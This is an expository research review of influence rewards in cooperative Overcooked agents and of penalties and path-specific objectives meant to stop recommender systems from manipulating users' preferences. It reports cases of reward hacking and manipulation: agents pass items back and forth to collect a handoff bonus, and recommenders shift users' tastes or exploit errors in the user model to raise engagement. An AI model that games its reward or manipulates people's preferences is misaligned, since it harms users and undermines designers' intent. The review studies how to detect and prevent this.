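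Taking only the positive part of the difference removes the reward for withholding help. Suppose, as before, that the partner plates the soup with probability 0.8 if it gets a plate and 0.2 if it doesn't, and that plating the soup counts as the follow-up. If the agent hands over plates half the time, handing one over now earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and withholding one earns nothing, whereas the KL measure rewarded both equally. But the average reward per step still falls as the agent helps more often, from 0.15 when it helps half the time to 0.054 at 90% and zero when it always helps.

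The formula also doesn't measure whether the follow-up helps. A large change in the kitchen could be a soup reaching the counter or an onion in the wrong place. Sheng and Paleja accept that influence need not benefit the task, so they keep the term small and rely on the task reward to separate good responses from bad. The raw value is about 0.001 a step, which they multiply by 5, so the agent typically gets a few thousandths of a point per step. At 0.005 a step, a 400-step game would yield 2 points. In their scoring, placing an onion in a pot earns 3 points, picking up the cooked soup earns 5 and delivering it earns 20, so a complete three-onion soup earns 34. The influence term therefore matters mainly early in training, before the agents have learned to deliver soup.

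A window K of intermediate length worked best. In a three-cook kitchen called Pipeline, where onions must pass along a chain to reach a pot, the average score rose by 31.7% when K went from 1 to 4, then fell by 32.1% when K went to 7, leaving it about 11% lower than with a window of one step. In a three-cook version of Asymmetric Advantages, the same changes gave a rise of 9.1% and a fall of 6.7%. Teammates often need a few steps to walk to where they can respond. Within a long window, though, they will probably take the salient action anyway, so predicting it gives little information about what caused it.

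### The failed handoff bonus

A designer could instead reward cooperation directly. Sheng and Paleja tried this by giving the agents a handoff bonus when one cook put an item down and another picked it up soon afterwards.

| Three-cook kitchen | Task reward | With influence term | With handoff bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline | 105.1 | 155.5 | 48.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 176.7 | 195.6 | 107.7 |

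The figures are averages over 12 training runs. The agents did worse with the bonus than with no extra reward. In some runs, they passed items back and forth to collect the bonus and neglected the soup. In others, they largely ignored it. The standard deviation between runs was almost as large as the average in Pipeline (47.7) and not far below it in Asymmetric Advantages (80.5).

The influence term is harder to exploit in this way because it gives no reward for a teammate's response that the observations already predict. If two cooks are swapping an onion and the next swap is certain, q and ω agree. However, the influence reward is also much smaller than the handoff bonus, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the reward's size. A handoff bonus of a few thousandths of a point might have done less damage.

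### What the influence term adds

The same experiments give the clearest measure of the influence term's effect. Sheng and Paleja trained teams with and without the term, changing nothing else, in 14 combinations of kitchen and team size. The table shows results for nine of these combinations, again averaged over 12 runs, alongside results for self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself.

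| Kitchen | Cooks | Task reward | With influence term | Self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline | 2 | 191.2 | 222.7 | 112.8 |
| Pipeline | 3 | 105.1 | 155.5 | 119.1 |
| Pipeline | 4 | 97.8 | 112.0 | 88.1 |
| Forced Coordination | 2 | 280.8 | 304.2 | 287.8 |
| Forced Coordination | 3 | 283.9 | 330.7 | 322.1 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 2 | 530.2 | 542.4 | 596.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 3 | 176.7 | 195.6 | 188.3 |
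| Coordination Ring | 3 | 206.6 | 213.5 | 262.5 |
| Cramped Room | 3 | 388.1 | 432.0 | 504.3 |

With this training algorithm, the influence term raised the average in all 14 cases, and with a second algorithm it did so in 12. Many of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs. The gain was largest in three-cook Pipeline, at 48%. Self-play had the highest average in five of the 14 cases, mostly in kitchens where cooks can earn points without a long chain of handovers.

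Even in Pipeline, where the influence term helped, agents trained with it scored less than half as much as a simple rule that Sheng and Paleja wrote by hand. Under this rule, three cooks take up separate positions and pass items along. Agents trained on task reward scored 68% less than the rule, which implies that the rule scored about 328 points.

A small test in a football simulator gave a similar result. Attackers with the influence term passed more often and scored in seven of ten episodes, compared with one of ten without it. Ten episodes are too few to say much about the size of the effect.

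Agents can also become more dependent on one another without being rewarded for it. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, had a language model write extra reward rules for Overcooked and kept the rules that led to the highest task score. As a diagnostic, they also measured the mutual information between the cooks' actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the kitchens that need the most coordination, the selected rules produced more interdependent actions, though mutual information, like any correlation between actions, is weak evidence of influence. The measurements played no direct part in selecting the rules, but the language model received them before writing each new set, so they may have shaped its suggestions.

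### Steering towards a good team

The agents that met people had gone through two more stages of training. First, Sheng and Paleja used the influence term to train a pool of five teams, along with a *diversity reward* for actions that were unusual among the teams. They then trained a network to look at the last 20 steps of play and estimate the probability p_t(m) that team m had produced them. If S(m) is team m's own score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the quality of the current play is

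$$Q(h_t) = \sum_{m} p_t(m)\,S(m)$$

Here h_t is the recent history, and Q has nothing to do with the Q-values above. The final agent trained with partners from the pool, who no longer learned, and received a steering reward on top of the task reward:

$$r^{steer}_t = \max\big(Q(h_{t+10}) - Q(h_t),\,0\big)$$

with a weight of 0.5. For example, suppose the play resembles a weak team (S = 0.2) with probability 0.7 and a strong one (S = 1) with probability 0.3. Its quality is then 0.44. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6 ten steps later, the quality is 0.68, and the agent gets half of the difference, 0.12.

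The steering reward is only partly a reward for influence, because the recognition network's quality estimate covers the whole team, including the learning agent. The agent can therefore raise the estimate by changing its own behaviour without changing its partners'. And because the agent is rewarded only for rises in the estimate, play that alternates between weak and strong patterns could in principle earn more steering reward than consistently strong play. Sheng and Paleja ignored falls to keep training stable, and the steering reward's low weight limits what such swings could earn.

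In simulation, the full method scored 231.7 in two-cook Pipeline, compared with 198.8 for MEP, a method that trains an agent with a deliberately varied population of partners. With three cooks, the scores were 148.3 and 126.6. In two-cook Asymmetric Advantages, where onions are close to the pot and rewards come early, self-play scored higher than the full method, at 800.9 compared with 775.7.

Sheng and Paleja also tested the agents with partners that were new to all of them. A language model, GPT-5-mini, chose each partner's moves while playing a cook with an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic personality. The steering agent averaged 186.9 with these partners, compared with 158.6 for GAMMA, which trains with partners produced by a generative model, and 133.7 for MEP. The steering agent beat MEP in 13 of the 18 combinations of personality, kitchen and team size.

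### Thirty people

Ten people each played alone with a machine, and another 20 played in pairs with a machine as the third cook. Everyone played with MEP, GAMMA and the steering agent in three kitchens. Players weren't allowed to talk, and the game advanced only after every cook had chosen an action, so the machine had no speed advantage.

| Condition | Steering agent | MEP | GAMMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
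| Pipeline, one person and one machine | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Forced Coordination, two people and one machine | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

These four differences were statistically significant. Each soup scores 34 points, so the steering agent's lead over MEP was equal to about one extra soup a game in Pipeline and slightly more in Forced Coordination. The study included 12 such comparisons, two for each kitchen and team size, and the other eight were not significant. Those eight include all the comparisons in Asymmetric Advantages and, more surprisingly, those in Pipeline with two people, which is the kind of long chain the method was designed for. With only ten people or ten pairs in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

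Sheng and Paleja adjusted their significance levels for the two comparisons within each kitchen, but not for all 12 comparisons together. Based on the p-values they report, adjusting for all 12 would leave only the win over GAMMA in Pipeline significant. The other three differences are still plausible because they agree with the simulations, but a larger study is needed to confirm them.

It's also unclear how much of the benefit to people came from the influence term. The steering agent had both the influence term and the steering stage, MEP had neither, and nobody played with an agent that had only one of them. The experiments that isolate the influence term used teams of programs that had trained together, and they show that it makes such teams better at discovering long chains of cooperation.

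People's opinions of the machines were less favourable than the scores. In the three-cook games, participants generally rated the steering agent well compared with the other two machines, but they trusted their human teammate more than any of the three. Sheng and Paleja also warn that a steering agent could disrupt coordination between the people on a team, or favour efficient patterns that some members dislike.

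### Paying for the partner's control

Both approaches so far need somebody to specify a good outcome, either as a task reward or as a score for each team. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) reverses the direction of the influence reward by rewarding the learning agent, an assistant, when its *partner's* actions have a large effect on the future. The assistant doesn't need to know or guess what the partner wants.

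The objective, *effective empowerment*, is

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, I\big(b_t;\, s^{+} \mid s_t\big)\right]$$

where b_t is the partner's action and s⁺ is a state at some randomly chosen later time, with near times more likely than distant ones. Suppose a soup is ready and the partner, who is near the pot, is equally likely to go for the soup or to fetch an onion. With no plate within reach, the soup stays where it is in both cases. With a plate, the soup leaves the pot in one case and not in the other. If the soup's position is all that matters, the mutual information rises from zero to ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and the assistant has a reason to leave a plate there.

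Standard empowerment uses the best possible mix of the partner's actions, while effective empowerment uses what the partner tends to do, which is easier to estimate from play. But if the partner goes for the soup 90% of the time, the same plate is worth only 0.325 nats, and if the partner always does so, it is worth nothing, even though that is when they need the plate most. The objective is therefore higher when the partner is undecided than when they have made up their mind. It is an open question whether a trained assistant would exploit this, for example by keeping its partner's options open for longer than the partner would like.

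The method estimates the mutual information with two networks. One scores how well a possible future fits the current state and both cooks' actions, and the other does so without access to the partner's action. Both learn by picking out the real future from among futures from other moments. The difference between their scores estimates how much the partner's action changed the chance of that future, and the assistant receives this difference as its reward. Training alternates between the networks and the assistant.

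Control over the future isn't the same as getting what one wants, so the paper also proves a link between the two. For a sufficiently long horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where J is the partner's average reward and β measures how reliably the partner chooses the better action. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. In the proof, the connection runs through the partner's goal. Over a long enough time, an action says something about the future only because it reveals what the partner is trying to do, and an action can reveal a goal only if the partner can do something about it. One assumption is that the partner can reach every state. Another is that the possible goals are spread evenly over the states, and J is an average over all of them. The theorem gives no guarantee to a particular cook who wants soup.

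The Overcooked tests used a simulated partner trained to imitate human play. The table compares the assistant with one that infers the partner's reward, one that acts at random, and one that uses AvE, an earlier method that estimates empowerment from how widely random play spreads out.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
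| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new assistant scored between 21% and 40% more than the random one. That is a real gain, but a random assistant is a weak baseline, and reward inference failed to beat it in two of the three kitchens. In Cramped Room, an assistant that pursued the older estimate of empowerment did much worse than the random one, so how a program estimates the partner's control can matter more than whether it rewards that control.

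In one game in Coordination Ring, the trained assistant waits for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then adds another to the same pot, although a second pot is already nearly full. Topping up the second pot would probably have produced a soup sooner, but following the partner gives the partner's choice of pot a larger effect. Unlike Hong and colleagues' agent, which was meant to steer its partner towards the efficient plan, the assistant would help its partner carry out even a bad choice.

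*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists several practical limits. The assistant has to observe the partner's actions and needs a lot of trial and error, and the experiments involved no real people. An assistant that could restrict its own observations might also raise the estimate without helping. The most basic objection is that people often want things that reduce their options. In the paper's example, a family that has a child can then travel to fewer places on holiday, so an assistant that maximised the family's options would work against them.

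### Control for whom, and over what

Giving one person in a kitchen more control may take control from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports 106 layouts of simulated grid worlds, outside Overcooked, in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. Maximising the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment instead raised the bystander's in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Over all 106 layouts, this increased the bystander's reward but reduced the user's, so the designer still has to decide how much weight to give each person's control.

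People may also care more about controlling the assistant than the kitchen. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained an Overcooked agent with extra rewards for certain jobs, such as putting onions in the pot or delivering dishes. The weights on these rewards varied at random from game to game, and the agent could see them, so it learned to behave differently under different weights. A person could later set the weights to "encourage", "discourage" or "neutral".

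In McDonald and Gonzalez's main experiment, 116 people played with the same agent in three conditions: they chose its settings, saw settings they couldn't change, or saw no settings. After allowing for differences in score, people's ratings of how effective and enjoyable the agent was were a little under one point higher on a 21-point scale when they had chosen its settings than when they could only see them. Most people were predicted to pick the partner they could control if given a free choice for a last game. People also penalised the agent more for departing from its settings if they had chosen those settings.

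In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though different settings would have scored at least as well. McDonald and Gonzalez think people preferred a partner whose behaviour is easy to predict. If so, when an agent steers people towards the highest score or the largest choice of futures, they may be willing to give up some of that for a partner that does as they ask.

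## Penalties and constraints measured against inaction

A recommender system can increase engagement by moving its users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, and an influence penalty lowers its score for doing so. To calculate the penalty before deployment, a designer has to predict how the system would change users' preferences and how those preferences would develop without it.

### Predicting a shift before deployment

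In their work on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues make both predictions with a model learned from a platform's existing records of which items it showed users and which item each user picked. They represent a user's preferences at step t as a vector u_t and each item as a vector x. The engagement from an item is the dot product x·u_t, which is high when the two vectors point the same way.

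The preferences are hidden, so a neural network estimates them from the user's history. An assumed *choice model* then uses the estimate to predict the user's next pick. In this model, the chance of picking an item is proportional to its share of the list times e^{βx·u}, where β is how consistently the user follows their own taste. Training adjusts the network so that the predicted picks match the recorded ones.

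To test a new recommender, the program lets it choose a list, samples a user's pick from the model, adds both to the history and repeats. The average over many runs is a forecast of how users' preferences would change.

The users in the records have already used an older recommender, which may have changed their preferences. A second network therefore estimates a user's initial preferences from their later choices. A third network predicts how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

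### What the penalty measures

Because it is hard to list every undesirable change in a person's tastes, Carroll and colleagues name a few developments they are willing to trust, called *safe shifts*, and penalise departures from them. The simplest safe shift is no change from the initial preferences, u_0. Another is the *natural preference shift*, which is ideally how a person's tastes would develop if they could see all available content and choose freely. No such data exist, so Carroll and colleagues use the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that chooses at random, u^rnd.

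The distance from a safe shift is

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{safe}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t \cdot u^{\pi}_t - x_t \cdot u^{safe}_t\big]$$

where x_t is the item the user picks under the recommender's policy π, and u^π_t is what their preferences have become. The distance is large if the user now values items that they would not have valued with the safe preferences. Training subtracts ν₁ times the distance from the initial preferences and ν₂ times the distance from the natural ones. After collecting terms, the reward at each step is

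$$(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,x_t \cdot u^{\pi}_t + \nu_1\,x_t \cdot u_0 + \nu_2\,x_t \cdot u^{rnd}_t$$

The penalised reward is a weighted average of how the user would rate an item now, how they would have rated it at the start, and how they would rate it if they had been given random recommendations instead. Carroll and colleagues gave the three ratings equal weight. If the current user would rate an item 0.9, the initial user 0.1, and the user after random recommendations 0.2, the item earns 0.4 instead of 0.9.

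### The engagement given up

Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Preferences and items were directions on a circle, and most users started near 130°. Users followed their tastes more consistently near 80° and most consistently near 270°, so a recommender could get the most engagement from users there. Users also expected future lists of recommendations to resemble the current one, and they drifted towards tastes that such lists would satisfy.

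Users shown random lists drifted mostly towards 80°. A recommender trained over a long horizon moved them in the opposite direction and concentrated them in one region. A recommender trained only on the current step did the same to a lesser degree.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
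| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The figures are averages over 1,000 runs, for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement from items that the users would originally have valued slightly below zero. The penalty reversed this but cut engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but it might matter to a company that sells advertising.

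The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise this sum, so its rise shows that the training worked, but not that the sum measures what is good for users. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they built the environment so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, which may not happen on a real platform.

A company would probably not want to train an unsafe recommender on real users, so the experimenters also trained the long-horizon recommenders inside the learned user model. When these recommenders were tested on the true simulated users, adding the penalty lowered engagement by 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48, and raised the sum from 3.36 to 15.52.

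### Three objectives with the same baseline

If a designer puts all the weight on the natural preferences (ν₂ = 1), the user's actual preferences drop out of the reward. Carroll and colleagues, in their work on changing reward functions, analyse this *natural-shift reward* in general form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{noop})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

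Here R_θ is the reward under preferences θ, and π_noop is the inaction policy. Each step is evaluated using the preferences the person would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing.

A stricter objective allows only policies under which the person's preferences evolve as they would if the agent did nothing (their natural reward evolution). Among these policies, it maximises the *real-time reward*, which scores each step by the person's preferences at that step.

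The third objective, *ParetoUD*, is a unanimity rule. It allows influence if every attainable set of preferences rates the policy at least as highly as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t R_\theta\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{noop}}\left[\sum_t R_\theta\right] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

A set of preferences is attainable if some policy could bring it about. Inaction always passes the test. If several policies pass, the rule picks one that no other passing policy beats under some preferences without doing worse under others.

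In the conspiracy example, Bob's natural self rates inaction at +10 a step and conspiracy material at −100, while his converted self rates inaction at −100 and conspiracy material at +100. All three objectives lead to inaction. Bob would stay as he is without the system, so the natural-shift reward uses only his natural ratings. The no-influence constraint rules out converting him. Under the unanimity rule, his natural self vetoes showing him conspiracy material, because over ten steps it rates constant inaction at 100 and a single showing, with inaction otherwise, at −10.

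The natural-shift reward protects Bob only because his views would develop well without the agent's influence. If his friends would have converted him to conspiracy theories anyway, the reward would favour showing him conspiracy material from then on, and the no-influence constraint would forbid the agent from talking him out of those beliefs.

| Example | Natural-shift reward | No-influence constraint | Unanimity rule |
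| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob and the conspiracies | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Derek the poet | Encourage him | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Clickbait | Always clickbait | Ordinary news | Ordinary news |
| Diana's trainer | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Charlie's water | Raise his target | Do nothing | Raise his target |

Carroll and colleagues adapt the second example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants to be a poet, though it would not make him happy, and he won't start unless his assistant encourages him. Without encouragement he would keep the ambition, so the natural-shift reward favours encouraging him for ever. Once he is a poet he hates it and rates each step at −10, but the objective does not count this rating because he would never have formed it without the assistant's influence.

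The same flaw appears in the clickbait example. A reader who has seen only ordinary news still trusts the recommender and would rate their first clickbait story highly. The natural-shift reward uses this trusting reader's ratings at every step, even after clickbait has made the real reader lose trust.

The unanimity rule avoids both harms but can approve other harms. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so his assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough to aim for three. Whatever his target, Charlie would rather be closer to it, so every set of preferences approves. The anxiety comes with holding a higher target, so it is the same on both sides of each comparison and cancels out. But Charlie's own rating falls from −1 to −5. Carroll and colleagues call the example somewhat implausible and leave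 open whether the result is acceptable.

The no-influence constraint is strict enough to forbid help that hardly anyone would object to. In a version of Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues describe, the partner comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Their liking for onions, θ, is a number between 0 and 1. It moves halfway to 1 each time they put an onion in the pot and halfway to 0 each time they deliver a soup. Starting from 0.5, a partner who makes a three-onion soup alone ends at 0.47. If the learning agent adds one of the onions, the partner ends at 0.44, so the constraint forbids this help.

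### What counts as doing nothing

All these methods depend on the inaction policy, which is hard to choose for a recommender. Even the random lists in the experiment moved users towards 80°. A random feed's effect also depends on what is available. If most of a platform's videos are angry, a random selection will be mostly angry too, and the penalty will treat the resulting tastes as natural.

In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction because a recommender based on users' votes would show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary, and the result depends on it. If clickbait were the default, readers would become disillusioned under inaction, and the no-influence constraint would forbid the recommender from preventing this.

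Carroll and colleagues reply that an inaction policy is still useful for theoretical analysis, and that designers should be especially cautious about influence where such a policy is hard to define. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't tell a platform which feed to use as the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes further and argues from research in psychology and design that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral. On that view, choosing a baseline means choosing one influence as the standard for judging the others.

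### Errors in the user model

The learned model underestimated the harm where it was greatest. The unpenalised long-horizon recommender's items were worth −1.09 under the natural preferences, but the model estimated their value at 2.05. It overestimated that recommender's sum (8.91 instead of 6.33) and underestimated the penalised one's (14.87 instead of 16.05). The estimated difference between the two sums was therefore almost 40% smaller than the actual difference, although the model still ranked the penalised recommender higher.

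These conditions were favourable because half the training records came from a recommender that showed the random baseline's lists 80% of the time, which gave the model many examples of behaviour close to the baseline. A platform that has always optimised for engagement may have few such records.

The model also depends on a correct assumption about how people choose. Carroll and colleagues found that a moderately wrong choice model did little harm to the estimates, but larger errors made them worse. A wrong choice model also predicted users' picks less accurately, so a designer could notice the error without knowing anyone's true preferences.

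An error is harder to detect when two explanations predict the same choices. *Recommended Selves* (2026) gives the example of someone who watches a video because it is eye-catching, although they don't prefer it to another. It draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that inferring preferences requires introspection and discussion as well as observed choices. A platform could ask its users what they prefer, but Kanwal and Tran point out that asking also shapes preferences. For example, people judge the same medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate.

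Better models would not be enough to fix these objectives. All three lead to harm or needless inaction in some of the 2024 analysis's examples, even though the analysis assumes that the designer knows every attainable set of preferences and how each arises.

### Good influence

Some systems are meant to change people. A tutor, for example, probably can't teach pupils much without changing their interests or beliefs. The no-influence constraint rules out such changes, and the natural-shift reward does not reward preferences for being better than those that would have developed naturally. The unanimity rule allows teaching if the pupil, both as a beginner and as an expert, would rate the result at least as highly as having no tutor.

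That condition can easily fail. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges now, but once she has exercised, she would want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, with exercise in place of conspiracy material, so under all three objectives the trainer doesn't nudge her.

Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that no objective based only on these ratings can do both, because the two problems are mathematically identical. Telling them apart requires information or a value judgement from outside the formula. This could come from what people think about being influenced, such as whether Diana signed up for the nudges. Carroll and colleagues' formalism can express such views only indirectly, and they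 suggest letting reward functions rate preference changes explicitly.

They also suggest that if no action passes the unanimity rule, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. This advice makes more sense for a feed that nobody asked for than for a trainer that its users chose. Kanwal and Tran propose a compromise that limits how far a system may diverge from a baseline policy, both at each step and in total. This allows some influence, but someone still has to choose the baseline and the limits.

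### Gaps in the penalty

An agent trained against a penalty may score well without doing what the designer wanted. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system that only minimised the distance from users' initial preferences would act to keep those preferences from changing. They combine several ratings partly to guard against such mistakes, but a combination can also miss some.

The distance formula leaves a gap because it compares how much the user values the items they picked, not the preferences themselves. Suppose a recommender moves a user from 130° to 230° on the circle and then shows items at 180°. The items are 50° from both the old taste and the new one, so their value is 0.64 under either taste and the distance is zero. Moving the user earns nothing by itself here, but if users at 230° were more consistent and so engaged more, the penalty would not discourage moving them there.

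Another limitation, which Carroll and colleagues note, is that the "preferences" in their model describe what drives behaviour in the moment and do not capture long-term preferences well. A recommender might leave someone's taste in videos unchanged and still get them to watch for longer than they would want on reflection.

A recommender trained inside the user model can also learn to exploit the model's errors. The experiment shows a faint sign of this. When evaluated with the model, the penalised recommender trained inside it scored higher than the one trained on the true users (15.15 against 14.87), but when evaluated with the true users, it scored lower (15.52 against 16.05). The difference is small here, but it could grow with a more capable recommender or a worse model.

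Tests of these penalties on real users are hard to find. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead models users who protect themselves by deliberately ignoring some recommendations to limit how far their opinions drift. It assumes, based on psychological research, that people's opinions return towards their own baseline when they consume less recommended content.

*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates users who click less to keep their opinions from drifting past a limit. The platform did best with users who always clicked at the same rate. When users adjusted their clicking to the drift, the platform could do better by recommending content closer to their original opinions, because they could then click more without exceeding the limit. These users in effect penalise the platform for changing their opinions, but they have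 to notice the drift first.

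## Objectives that leave out the effect through the person

A penalty on preference shifts gives a recommender a reason to hold its users' preferences close to the baseline. A designer can instead calculate the reward as if the recommender had no effect on those preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing or preserving them. To do this, the designer has to know the routes by which the recommender's choices affect its reward.

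### Reading the incentive off a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* draws a decision problem with arrows showing what directly affects what. In Everitt and colleagues' recommender diagram, one node is the decision (which posts to show) and another is the quantity the recommender maximises (the user's clicks). Other nodes include the user's opinions before and after seeing the posts. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, because some posts suit the user better than others. Another path runs from the posts through the user's opinions after seeing them to the clicks.

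A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives a numerical example of such a case. A recommender picks five posts, and the user views them in order, stopping at the first one they don't click. The user clicks a cat post with probability 0.5 and a panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who clicks a panda post becomes a panda fan and clicks every later one. Five cat posts earn 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts earn 2.00, so the recommender does best by showing panda posts.

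Everitt and colleagues say that there is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π*, some alternative decision d gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,U_{X_d} \mid pa^D\,\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,U \mid pa^D\,\big]$$

Here U is the total reward and pa^D is what the agent can observe when it decides. X_d is the value X would have had under decision d, and U_{X_d} is the reward if the agent keeps to its actual decision but X takes that other value. In the example, let X be the user's opinion and d the decision to show five cat posts. The recommender still shows five panda posts, but the user never becomes a fan, so it gets 0.66 clicks instead of 2.00. The two sides differ, so the recommender has an incentive to control the user's opinion.

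The danger is visible from the diagram, without these numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. The user's original opinions don't meet this condition. The recommender would gain if it could choose them, but no arrow leads to them from the posts.

There can be no incentive without a path in the diagram, whatever the numbers are. A path makes an incentive possible but not certain, and the diagram can't show how strong an incentive is or whether it outweighs another. Whoever draws the arrows also has to know the causal relationships beforehand.

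*Intent* is a related idea with the same graphical test. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), intent concerns why an agent chose its policy, whereas a control incentive concerns what optimal policies could gain or lose through the variable. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) explains that one test for intent is whether the agent would choose differently if it knew the effect was guaranteed. If every user would become a panda fan after the first post anyway, the recommender would do better to open with a cat post and follow it with four panda posts, getting 2.5 clicks instead of 2. So, loosely speaking, the recommender opened with a panda post in order to change the user.

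### Cutting one path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the diagram into a training method. The designer starts by choosing a *delicate* variable Z, meaning one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A user's political views might be an example. The designer then picks a default action ā and predicts what Z would be if the agent took it. Finally, the training program scores each candidate action a by the reward it would bring if everything except Z responded to it:

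$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

Z_ā is the predicted value of Z under the default, and π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. In this calculation, Z no longer depends on a, so no path runs from the action through Z to the reward. The path still exists in the world, because a real user sees the posts and may change their mind.

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to set the default. The designer can simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how Z usually develops, or hold Z at its current value. They consider simulating a trusted policy the most principled choice. In every case, the predicted Z must not depend on the action being scored, because that would restore the path through Z. Everitt and colleagues had earlier proposed rewarding the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences, which amounts to holding Z fixed.

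The choice of default can change what the recommender shows. Suppose the designer's trusted policy is a mixed feed. After the first post, this feed would turn 30% of users into panda fans, whether or not they would click on the candidate's posts.

| Posts shown | Clicks from real users | Score with original opinions | Score with opinions from the mixed feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five cats | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
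| Five pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 | 1.06 |
| One cat, then four pandas | 1.30 | 0.82 | 1.33 |

An ordinary recommender would show five pandas. If the objective holds users' opinions at their original values, the best choice is five cats, which gets the platform about half as many clicks. If it uses the mixed feed as the default, the best choice is a cat followed by four pandas. The recommender then caters to tastes that the mixed feed would have produced, which its actual users may not have.

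### Ice cream and articles

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea in a small game where an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The short path earns 10 points and the long path earns 1, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. A second agent has an objective that holds the person's position fixed at "on the path", so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

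To check the result, the researchers subtracted 11 points for pushing, a penalty that neither agent had seen in training. The ordinary agent scored −1 and the path-specific agent scored 1. In another version, each action had a 10% chance of being random, so the path-specific agent sometimes pushed the person by accident. It then took the short path, because the person was already in the river. Farquhar and colleagues think this responsiveness is often desirable. But the agent would have no reason to help the person out of the river, since its objective ignores the agent's effect on where the person is.

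The second test used Krueger and colleagues' recommender simulation, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often, and users grew more interested in the topics the recommender showed them. The simulation's outer training loop used a score to choose which recommenders to copy. Farquhar and colleagues changed this score by calculating it with users' preferences held at a default. They did not hold loyalty fixed, because they assumed that a recommender may fairly earn it through good service.

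Over 100 runs, the new score slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and loyalty changed about as much as before. The three kinds of default gave similar results, though the simulated policy did slightly better. None increased training time by more than 15%.

The preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate recommendations caused more, because users saw the same topics more often. Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to move recommenders between groups of users, so that a recommender would benefit less from having changed its users. In this test, the remedy slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

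### Influence as a side effect

Suppose a panda post attracts 60% of new users instead of 40%. With opinions held at their original values, five panda posts now score 1.38 and five cat posts still score 0.97. The path-specific recommender therefore shows pandas and turns 60% of its users into fans, as an ordinary recommender would. It has no incentive to change anyone's opinion, but the posts that best suit users' original opinions also change those opinions. Farquhar and colleagues give a more worrying version, in which the content that most interests a user also radicalises them.

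The method is safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter pressure from many directions, but this is a guess. They acknowledge that stability is hard to prove and that one bad example is enough to disprove it, and their own recommender simulation was unstable.

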